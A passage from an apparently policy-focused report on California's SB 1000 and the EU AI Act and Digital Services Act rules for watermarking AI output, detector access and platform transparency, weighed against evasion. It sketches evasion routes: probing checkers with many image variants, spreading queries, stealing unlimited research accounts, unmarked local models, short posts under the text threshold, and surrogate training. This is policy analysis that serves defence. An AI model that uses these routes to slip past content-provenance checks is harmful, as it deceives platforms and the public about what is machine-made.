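- accepts uploads and web links, and lets other software use it.

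A company can send users to another organisation's tool instead if it meets the same conditions.

The new name is more accurate, since the tool only has to read marks that the company has added. The law does not require anyone to publish a detector that recognises fakes by their flaws or one that finds bots. It also does not cover text, so it does not address accounts that post machine-written messages.

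Companies may set reasonable limits on access in response to demonstrable security risks or "to prevent misuse of the tool for malicious purposes". Morrison Foerster lists the second reason among SB 1000's changes. That reason should let companies limit access for someone who submits thousands of variants of one image to find out when the mark disappears.

Another part of the law makes this harder to enforce. Companies can't collect more personal information from the tool's users, or require more for access, than they strictly need to comply. They could slow down heavy traffic from one internet address, but would probably struggle to justify asking all users to prove who they are, as a vetted system would. An evader who spreads his queries across many addresses is therefore hard to stop.

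In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the bill's author acknowledges that some marking methods can't yet withstand deliberate attack, including *spoofing* (adding a false mark). The law requires marks to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible.

### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that machines can recognise it as artificial. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Unlike California's law, it covers text.

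The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announces a voluntary code that explains how companies can comply. Anthropic has signed it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026), and so has Google, according to Belfiore's *IA générative* (2026). Anthropic is applying its marks worldwide, while OpenAI chose to add a watermark to text and code generated in the EU, according to Bonk's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (2026). An operator elsewhere may therefore still get unmarked text from OpenAI's models.

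Companies that sign the code have to provide a detection tool, usually free. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes who gets what:

| User | Access under the code |
|---|---|
| Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, trusted flaggers, independent researchers and civil society groups | Free, with no limit on volume |
| Other users of most providers | Free in principle |
| Other users of a provider with under a million monthly users | The provider may charge heavy users a fair fee if the tool is expensive to run |

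This gives legal backing to something like the 2021 proposal to give civil society privileged access, but without its query limits, which applied to the hubs' accounts in case someone stole a password. Under the code, some accounts have no volume limit, which makes them the most worth stealing. The provider can still watch for suspicious patterns, and it has to decide who counts as an independent researcher, since an evader may claim to be one.

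The code also requires companies to make their watermark checkers work together by 2 February 2027, so that a journalist doesn't have to try each company's tool in turn. Companies could route queries through a standard interface, put a readable signpost in the content, run a shared checker or find a comparable solution. A shared checker would also be convenient for evaders, because they could test a file against every company's mark in one place.

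Detectors that recognise AI content after someone has stripped its marks remain optional. Under the code, they are considered not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements, according to Slaughter and May. Like California's law, the code requires companies to give the public access to checkers for their own marks, but not to the detectors that researchers have been training evaders against.

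Its effect on social bots will probably be small. Companies don't have to watermark text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), and most social media posts are shorter than that. A platform could normally make up for short posts by analyzing an account's posts together, but that won't help if none of them are watermarked. An operator can also run a downloaded model on his own machine and turn off any watermarking the software adds.

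### What platforms have to reveal

A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, applies to the platforms' own detectors. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation separately for each official EU language. They also have to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the Act. These figures might expose a gap between languages in a private detector, like the gap between Botometer's results for German and American politicians.

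Article 40 of the Act lets researchers apply through a national regulator for data that platforms don't publish, to study risks such as election manipulation. The regulator checks that applicants are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if sharing the data would create significant security weaknesses or reveal confidential information, including trade secrets. Regulators can also ask a platform to explain how its algorithms work.

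The Act therefore has the main parts of a controlled release: vetting, published error rates and a way to object on security grounds. It doesn't oblige platforms to let the public run their bot detectors. However, it gives researchers access to data rather than to the detectors themselves. To measure how often a detector wrongly flags genuine users, they would need its decisions on a sample of accounts and enough information to judge each account independently. A platform worried about evasion is likely to resist releasing both together, since they would also be well suited to training a surrogate.
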